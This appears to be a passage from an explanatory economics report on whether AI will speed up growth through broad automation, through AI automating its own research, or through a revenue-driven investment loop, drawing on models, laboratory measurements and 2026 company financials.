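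Jones and Tonetti's full simulation adds time and a feedback loop, in which automation leads to new ideas, the ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Growth speeds up, but very slowly. In the January 2026 version, output per person was only 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti warned that the numbers would change, and the March version lowered the 2060 figure to 13 percent. In the May slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) put it at 15 percent.

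The two main reasons these forecasts are low are the low σ and the speed at which machines improve. In the March version, machines get better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, which is the historical figure for American private business. Jones and Tonetti also tried the computer industry's figure, 9.5 points, for the whole economy. Growth then passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

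The forecast is also sensitive to how good AI is at research. When Jones and Tonetti added a one-off 25 percent rise in research productivity to the January version, the gain by 2040 rose from 4 percent to 22 percent.

So the 4 percent figure shows what would happen if AI continued the automation of the past 70 years at roughly the pace already reached. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist could have built it ten years ago. Long-run data are a reasonable place to start, but they give little weight to the last few years of AI progress, the main reason anyone expects the future to be different.

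### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, look at what happens once machines can replace people throughout production. In the simplest version, output is:

Y = AK + BL

K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, A is how much each machine produces, and B is how much each worker produces. Since machines can build more machines, A is also the rate at which they could multiply if all their output went into making new ones.

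Suppose a machine produces output worth half its cost each year, and its owners spend 40 percent of that on new machines. The stock of machines then grows by 20 percent a year, before wear and tear. Today growth like this would soon slow down because there wouldn't be enough people to run the new machines. But if machines can also do the workers' jobs, the stock can keep growing by 20 percent a year with no new inventions. If the machines improve as well, growth accelerates. Most income then goes to the owners of machines, though wages could rise or fall.

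This result supports the broad-automation account, because growth takes off even if AI never does any research. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

Trammell and Korinek also consider whether land and raw materials would stop the process. Natural resources currently account for less than 5 percent of income. If that share stayed at 5 percent, growth wouldn't accelerate forever, but its long-run rate would still be more than ten times higher than without automation. Energy seems unlikely to run short soon, since people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the ground as sunlight, but building power stations and mines takes time. Trammell and Korinek don't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

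Jones and Tonetti disagree with Trammell and Korinek less than their conclusions suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes if machines eventually take over every task. Trammell and Korinek accept that if machines could build more machines but couldn't replace people in making consumer goods, consumption could be held back even as the machines multiplied. Trammell and Korinek start with machines that can do all the work, while Jones and Tonetti focus mostly on how long it takes to get there.

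### How fast is fast enough

One reply to Jones and Tonetti is that bottlenecks matter, but AI could remove them quickly enough for growth to take off anyway. Their own model gives a rough idea of how quickly. When machines take over some of the remaining human tasks, people concentrate on the rest and get more of them done. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this adds about x/(1 − σ) to yearly growth in output per worker, provided the machines improve fast enough to handle their extra tasks.

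With σ at 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining human work each year, the historical pace, adds about 2.4 percentage points to annual growth, though other changes in productivity cancel out some of that. At that pace, the amount of human work left halves in about 41 years. If AI halved it every five years, automation would add nearly 20 points. The exact value of σ matters less here than it did in the table, because going from 0.2 to 0.5 only raises the multiplier from 1.25 to 2, while the speed of automation could change by much more.

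Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. By contrast, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes AI research in which the work only humans can do shrinks too slowly, so it makes up a growing share of the cost and eventually sets the overall pace.

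To halve human work every five years, AI would have to automate it about eight times as fast as earlier machines did. Coey gives one reason to expect at least some speedup: firms have a strong incentive to aim new inventions at whatever is holding them back. Jones and Tonetti's model has only one general stock of ideas, so nobody in it can target inventions this way.

But firms have always had that incentive, and the historical 1.7 percent already includes its effects. The better argument is that AI is more general than earlier machines. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. A better language model improves at many kinds of office work at once, while a better combine harvester only improves harvesting. Models such as *GATE* (2025) reflect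 some of this by linking automation to computing power and algorithms. It is much less clear whether progress will spread across physical tasks in the same way.

### How much work must stay human

The two sides disagree most about how much essential work machines will be unable to do over the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep rewiring old buildings, running kindergarten classes and calming confused dementia patients at night for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to do better than people by about 2030 at any such task that matters for growth, and the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In the fastest case in Jones's slides, growth reaches 13 percent a year. Bayesian Investor thinks bottlenecks such as energy would remain after 2030, but the difficulty of replacing human workers would no longer matter much.

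That forecast makes the big assumption that physical work will follow the same trend as cognitive work. Fable 5.2's rapid gains in controlling robots came in a simulator, and rewiring a real house is much harder.

It also matters why a task stays human and what depends on it, which a single percentage for "work that must stay human" would not show. Trammell and Korinek mention Korinek's conjecture that people may still want humans for childcare, sport, religious services and oversight of AI. If kindergarten teachers stay human, factories can still build robots as fast as before. As manufactured goods got cheaper, teachers' pay would make up more of national income, and officially measured growth could slow even while the number of robots exploded. But if only people can repair the robots, the number of robots can't grow much faster than people can repair them.

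Nobody has measured what share of tasks can never be automated. Surveys of how people spend their working hours wouldn't settle the question, since a doctor who spends an hour with a patient may not need to. Jones and Tonetti try three versions: one in which about 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, one in which machines eventually do everything, and one in which the human share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. They chose these to illustrate the possibilities, not from data. At the historical pace of automation, the choice makes no visible difference for about 75 years, but at the computer industry's pace, whether growth explodes before 2060 depends on the version.

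The evidence on the elasticity between tasks is better, though indirect. Studies of how easily machines can replace workers usually find an elasticity of about 0.5, with recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms automating new tasks when wages rise, so Jones and Tonetti reason that the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. They also point out that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent more recently, even though computing power became vastly more plentiful. The model predicts such a fall when the elasticity is below one.

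None of this gives an exact value for the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January and 0.3 in March, and Bayesian Investor reports 0.2 for a later version. The choice can greatly change estimates of AI's effects. According to The Scaffold's *The work that remains*, a newsletter article, Anthropic estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if tasks were independent, but only 0.7 to 0.9 points with an elasticity of 0.5. Anthropic assumed the 0.5 and didn't measure it, although the newsletter calls the result empirical confirmation that bottlenecks matter.

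Even the pace of past automation is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge in which years machines did each one. In the January version of their paper, they called this the main weakness in their results. When they halved ChatGPT's estimate of the pace, their lower bound on how fast machines outpaced people in private business fell from about 6 percentage points a year to 1.2.

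A better measure of how fast tasks are being automated may be the most useful thing economists could produce soon, because they don't need to know which tasks will stay human forever to produce it. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. If AI is now taking over human work much faster than 1.7 percent a year, the change should show up in the number of automated tasks before it shows up in economic growth, since switching a task to machines adds little to output at first.

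## The rival account: AI that automates AI research

On the research-first account, AI at first needs to automate only the industry that builds it. It could then improve faster and faster while most shops and offices carried on as before. The rest of the economy would change later, with much more capable systems. This acceleration depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

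### How the loop works

The loop works by improving algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency by how much computing power a training run needs to reach a given level of ability, so efficiency doubles when that requirement halves. By its figures, the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years.

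One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. Researchers use their best model to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next.
2. With this help, they find better algorithms sooner.
3. The better algorithms turn the same computing power into a more capable model, and may also make it cheaper to run, so the laboratory can afford more copies.
4. The new model does more of the research, or does it better, and helps to find the next set of algorithms.

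Feedback like this is common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software engineers use to design better chips. Yet steady progress in chips has taken increasing research effort, because ideas get harder to find. AI research has also used up some of its easiest gains. For instance, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions removing duplicated text from training data, which helps a lot the first time but can't be repeated.

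Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. But if each new idea is harder to find than the last, even fully automated research could slow down. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of machines has to add enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty.

### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. In their model, this happens when:

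Return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithms > 1

All three are elasticities. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent. The other two measure the rest of the loop, namely how much a more capable AI adds to research effort and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

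To put numbers on capability, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They put the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then becomes:

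1 × response of research effort × 6.5 > 1

To meet the condition, each extra point on the index has to add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet it if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

Suppose algorithms improve by 1 percent, so the next model scores about 0.065 points higher. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, effort rises by about 1 percent, which eventually improves algorithms by another 1 percent, and the cycle continues. If each point raises effort by only 9 percent, the second improvement is about 0.56 percent and the third about 0.32 percent, so the gains shrink toward zero.

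Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the real figure at 9 percent. When Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points on the index in the meantime, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points comes to about 9 percent per point.

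This is probably too high as an average for the period, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research needs experiments as well as staff. But the figure may be higher for the latest points. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress run from about threefold to tenfold a year. If the true figure were tenfold and research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent. A loop worth 9 percent per point would then already sustain itself. But research inputs may now be growing faster, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that AI progress isn't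 yet self-sustaining.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. In the 9 percent example, the original 1 percent improvement and all the later improvements it leads to add up to about 2.3 percent. If staff and computing power kept growing at their old rates, such a loop would eventually make algorithms improve more than twice as fast as they would without it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similarly uncertain answer by another method. It separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the computing power it needs to do them, and finds that both have to improve quickly. If AI only needs less computing power per task, the tasks it can't do hold research back. If it only learns new tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work. The return on efficiency has to be above 1, and the paper estimates it at 1.07,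 with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The loop sustains itself in 49 percent of the paper's simulations. It does so in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

### If AI did all the software research

Those estimates are for AI that does part of the research, while Davidson and colleagues consider what could happen once it does all of it. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, they assume full automation of software research and automation of 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Within six years, growth in the simulation becomes explosive and reaches a singularity, where a quantity in the model becomes infinite. The simulation stops being realistic before that point, as Jones and Tonetti's model does before incomes become infinite.

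Two kinds of feedback produce this result. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and a larger economy funds more research. The result therefore depends on the world outside the laboratory, although it requires very little automation there.

The simulation doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate how strong the loop has been so far. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, worked on both papers. A loop that is too weak today could become strong enough as AI takes over the remaining research tasks. The simulation leaves open whether, and when, AI can take over all of them.

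### Computing power, data and judgement

A laboratory with a million automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If more researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments, the feedback loop will slow down however good the researchers are. Erdil and Barnett doubt that the loop would last for this reason.

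Much depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative cost of the two, but their results were inconclusive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that falls between the extremes:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

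With computing power fixed, ten times as much research labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast. Returns diminish steeply, but the speed of progress has no ceiling unless the elasticity is below one. Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy has the same kind of ceiling.

The size of training runs could be a limit too, because some algorithms bring big gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in one 100,000 times larger. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that much past progress came from such algorithms. Automated researchers might therefore find excellent algorithms that bring little benefit until the laboratory has more chips.

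Davidson agrees that this weakens the loop, but thinks the effect is probably small. If companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, their training runs won't have grown much between measurements, so most of the progress they record didn't depend on larger runs. That is a good answer if companies do measure progress this way, but Davidson is guessing that they do and asks them to publish the data.

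Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which makes the size of training runs look less important. Kaplan can see figures that outsiders have to estimate. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

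Two OpenAI models fit this account. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, the first stage of training, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

But Kaplan's statement does little to rule out a shortage of computing power for experiments. A laboratory can keep its final training run small and still use enormous computing power to find out how to do so. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

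Much of what is called "algorithmic progress" may be better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The balance could be different for large models, but if it isn't, the loop depends heavily on whether AI can keep improving its own training data. Filtering out bad text looks like a one-off gain, but Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, where there may be much more left to do.

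Human judgement is the hardest limit to measure. AI is already very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude tries to make a small model's training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs wouldn't speed up nearly as much. Anthropic also reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, including deciding which problems matter and when to give up on an approach.

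Anthropic tested part of this using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice about what to do next. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

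Anthropic has also had a group of Claude agents run a research project on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

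Better judgement would ease the shortage of computing power too, because a lab that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. AI seems to be learning to choose experiments, at least when someone else has set the goal, though setting the goal may be the last part of research it learns.

### What laboratories have measured

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day to the company's products and systems as they had in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of it. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. Human review of the code has also become a new bottleneck.

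The fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report and objected to its small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's research has also found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

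Controlled trials avoid self-reports but have begun to err in the opposite direction, by understating AI's effect. To measure that effect, a trial needs people to do some of their work without AI. In a February update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) reported that developers now expected so much help from AI that the trials were missing the tasks where it would help most, and probably some of its heaviest users. METR concluded that its estimate was likely too low.

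One way around this is to give everyone an AI model and vary how good it is. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

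This is close to what Cunningham and colleagues need, because it measures the value of a better model directly. If the speedup applied to all of AI research, it would meet their 15 percent threshold as long as the two models were less than about four points apart on the index. But the speedup comes from a single task whose result a computer can easily check, and gains on such tasks are likely to be larger than gains across research as a whole.

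METR has also tried to measure the pace of a whole laboratory. It studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal test results, staffing data and about 15 interviews. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

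Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computing power, and the extra experiments then account for some of the speedup. Allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The share depends partly on definition, since the company might never have bought the chips without AI. But a self-sustaining acceleration has to work with a fixed amount of computing power, and by that standard Tadepalli is right to count the chips separately.

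Progress at OpenAI also appears to have sped up. In November 2026 the company published figures on how well 13 models predict text after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured prediction error on its own code, so the figures may not reflect progress on other material. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from AI's help with research rather than from larger training runs or better data.

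Even a reliable finding that progress had doubled wouldn't show that it had become self-sustaining, because a loop worth 9 percent per point could eventually double it too. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how fast each laboratory's staff, chips and algorithms are growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly meets this request, with measures of how much research AI does and how the company divides its computing power.

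It would also help to know which research tasks remain. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading laboratory into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, but the list lets researchers see which parts of the job a test covers. Most tests include nothing like managing five projects at once with no clear measure of success.

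### Better at research than at everything else

The loop only requires AI to become good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, useful for improving AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate even if broad ones don't.

Suppose an automated laboratory finds a way to train models twice as efficiently. The new model might be much better at programming and designing experiments, because a computer can check much of that work and generate plenty of practice problems. It might be only slightly better at running a building site or settling a dispute between two departments, because there is little data on how to do those things well. The next round of research would still be faster, so the loop would continue, while the economy improved only modestly. Test results since 2025 look somewhat like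 this, with AI much stronger at mathematics and coding than at many ordinary jobs, which it still fails to do.

Something similar can happen within AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI, or a person, found a way to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and people could easily mistake it for the start of a much larger acceleration. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and least with new model designs.

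Progress on a narrow goal might also spread to other work. An automated laboratory working only to raise test scores could discover how to make models learn from very few examples, and such a model could pick up office work quickly. Anthropic expects AI that can automate AI research to have skills that carry over to the rest of science, with robotics perhaps following soon after. This is plausible for fields that can run their experiments on computers. In other fields, progress would have to wait for data from the physical world. Anthropic points out, for example, that no amount of intelligence can reveal a drug's effects over decades of use until people have taken it for that long.

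Transformative AI has to change the world, and automating AI research may not be enough to do that. A laboratory could have an enormously capable AI researcher and still need years of data from hospitals, factories and offices before its models could do most of the work there. The research-first account therefore also requires broad capabilities to follow narrow ones, and there is much less evidence for that than for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

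### Why it would still be gradual

Self-improving AI doesn't have to start with a single event, though people often describe it that way. AI already does part of the research, and its share is growing. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. New designs as important as the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, come years apart, and most of the work in between is making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI can speed up that work without making a great discovery, which is the main way this account differs from the single-discovery one.

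Crossing Cunningham and colleagues' threshold wouldn't feel like an event either. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling each year and the loop is slightly above the threshold, so that a 1 percent rise in efficiency increases monthly improvement by 1.1 percent. The first doubling of efficiency takes a little over seven months and the next a little under seven. The doubling time halves after ten doublings, or about four and a half years. People at the laboratory might not know for a year or more that they had crossed the threshold. A much stronger loop would accelerate much faster, but still continuously.

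Near a singularity, the curve would become so steep that the distinction would hardly matter. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that a singularity is harder to reach than the recent economic models suggest. Growth can be faster than exponential forever without becoming infinite at any date. To reach a singularity, the time taken by each cycle of AI improving AI has to shrink towards zero. But laboratories need time to run experiments, train the next model and put it to work. AI could probably help them shorten all of these steps a good deal, but once they couldn't shorten them any further, the period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end.

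## How sales and workplace use produce better AI

AI research needs chips and staff, and the money for them comes from customers and from investors who expect more customers. This creates a second feedback loop. A useful model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the computing power and data used to build a more capable model. That model can take on more tasks and so earn more.

The commercial loop could speed up AI even if AI never did any AI research. On the broad-automation account, the loop would take AI from answering a firm's emails to running its whole customer service department. On the research-first account, developers also need the loop, at least early on, to pay for experiments.

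### Epoch AI's model of the loop

*GATE*, a computer model that Epoch AI released in 2025, simulates the loop for the world economy. It works in five steps:

1. The economy invests part of its output in AI. The money pays for chips, data centres and research into better hardware and software.
2. The investment increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips count for twice as much.
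3. Some effective compute goes into training larger models and some into running more copies of them. Together these determine what share of tasks AI can do and how much work it gets done on each.
4. AI, people and ordinary capital such as buildings produce the economy's output. Tasks that AI can't do yet may hold output back.
5. Part of the extra output goes back into AI, and the process repeats.

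Growth can accelerate in GATE because automation gives the economy more reason to invest in AI and more resources to invest. This acceleration can slow because building data centres quickly costs extra and energy can run short. Users of the model can also add a fixed resource, such as land, or make investors uncertain about how much computing power automation will take, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment. GATE therefore produces a range of scenarios that depend on the user's assumptions, such as how easily AI can substitute for people.

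GATE's biggest simplification is that a single benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions, aiming to maximize the value of consumption over time. In reality, companies make these decisions while competing, copying each other and worrying about running out of cash. So GATE is more useful for estimating how much AI investment would be worthwhile under given assumptions than for predicting how much will happen.

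Epoch AI lists other weaknesses in the model. The set of tasks never changes, so no new kinds of work appear. The same simple rule determines when AI takes over each task, whether it is physical or office work. Workers who lose their tasks either all move smoothly into other work or all leave the labour force for good. Technology outside AI doesn't improve.

GATE also leaves out the quantity and quality of data, which may be a serious omission for ordinary work. An AI that can't repair a boiler may lack examples of boiler repair and a suitable robot body, and more computing power wouldn't supply either.

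### Adding money to the condition for acceleration

The research loop can sustain an acceleration by itself if its strength is above one. Cunningham and colleagues work out what changes when a better model also brings in money. The money can buy data and computing power for training, which improve the next model directly. It can also buy computing power for research, which improves the algorithms and then the model. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the research loop and these two money loops add up to more than one:

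R + y × (t + d) + y × a × e > 1

- R is the strength of the research loop.
- y is the percentage by which income rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent.
- t and d are the responses of capability to training computing power and to data.
- a is the response of capability to algorithms.
- e is the eventual response of algorithms to the computing power used in research.

Here, the income AI brings in pays for computing power, so computing power is no longer an outside input. "Income" can mean a whole country's output, one company's revenue, or everything a laboratory has to spend, including investors' money.

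Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate R at 0.6, so the money loops would have to add about 0.4. They put t at 6.5, the same as a, but don't estimate y. With that value of t, computing power for training would supply the 0.4 on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised income by about 7 percent.

Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its models gained about 16 points on the index over a similar period, so revenue rose by about 18 percent per point, compounded.

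But 18 percent is much too high as an estimate of the revenue gained from better models. Some of the new revenue came from firms finding uses for abilities the models already had, and some probably came at the expense of rivals. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recent growth partly to aggressive price cuts.

The condition also assumes that twice the money buys twice the chips, which is doubtful when every laboratory is buying at once. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 because it needed more hardware than expected and had to pay a premium for it. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. GATE includes this kind of cost for building in a hurry.

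Revenue also cannot keep rising like this without a much larger economy. Two more fourteenfold increases would take Anthropic's current pace of sales to almost $16 trillion a year, about half the output of the United States. Well before that, AI companies could grow only by making their customers much richer or by taking over most of what they now spend on wages. So far, AI's measured contribution to GDP is small. Cunningham and colleagues say AI investment might "run out of GDP", meaning that productivity wouldn't grow fast enough to pay for it.

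The commercial loop could therefore be strong for one company for several years and still be weak for the economy. To last longer, it would have to produce the broad automation its investors are betting on.

### Customers and investors

Anthropic told potential investors in October 2026 that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). It later reported $16.96 billion in the filing for its share sale. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The gap is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

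Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that the company scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, using internal data that no outsider has verified. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

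| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Run-rate revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of September) |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

OpenAI's figures imply costs of about $21 billion in the quarter, so customers paid for a little under half. The rest has to come from investors or from money it raised earlier. The company is raising more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has received a first $11 billion.

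Anthropic was in a similar position in 2025, when it had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Customers covered only about a third of its costs that year. By the third quarter of 2026 they covered all of them, excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations. With those included, Anthropic lost a little over half a billion dollars. Tully reports that Anthropic earned about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing power at the end of 2025, and just over $2 by the second quarter of 2026.

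Customers therefore pay for most of what Anthropic does now, but its plans depend much more on expectations. As of September 30 it had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity. This is more than 11 times its run-rate revenue, though the payments extend to 2045. Current sales would just about cover the roughly $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030, which averages about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months.

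Anthropic would need to raise its sales by almost half to pay that, before salaries or anything else. The company has just grown by 47 percent in three months, so the bet isn't absurd, but it is risky, mainly because the obligations are much firmer than the sales. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of the spending in the seven large infrastructure contracts Tully examined, while its customers can leave at any time.

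Investors have given Anthropic a large cash reserve. The company raised $65 billion in May and another $81.3 billion when it went public in November, the largest IPO on record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion.

Revenue and investment are linked because investors pay attention to sales, so both could fall if a new model disappointed customers. Azhar (2026) finds in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Some of those customers would have kept paying for the older models, but the figure suggests that a laboratory that stopped improving its models could lose business quickly.

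### Office work as training material

Selling AI to businesses can also help developers work out what to train it on. Erdil and Barnett's company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces that turn office work into tasks a model can practise and a computer can grade.

For example, a developer could train a model to process invoices by simulating a firm's inbox, supplier list and accounting software, then adding thousands of invented invoices, including some with wrong totals and some that the firm has already paid. The model practises on them, and a program checks whether it paid the right suppliers the right amounts. The next model handles invoices better, so more firms buy it, and the developer learns from their complaints which problems the simulation left out.

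A firm that wants to automate a process usually has to decide what counts as doing it correctly. An AI developer needs much the same information to build an environment where a model can practice that process. Each process that firms automate can therefore make the next version of the model easier to train.

The pace of automation depends on how well a model's skills carry over from one task to another. If practice with invoices also makes a model better at insurance claims and payroll, a few hundred training environments might cover most office work. If it doesn't, developers will have to build environments for one process after another, and automation will be gradual. In either case, better AI could speed up automation by helping to build the environments.

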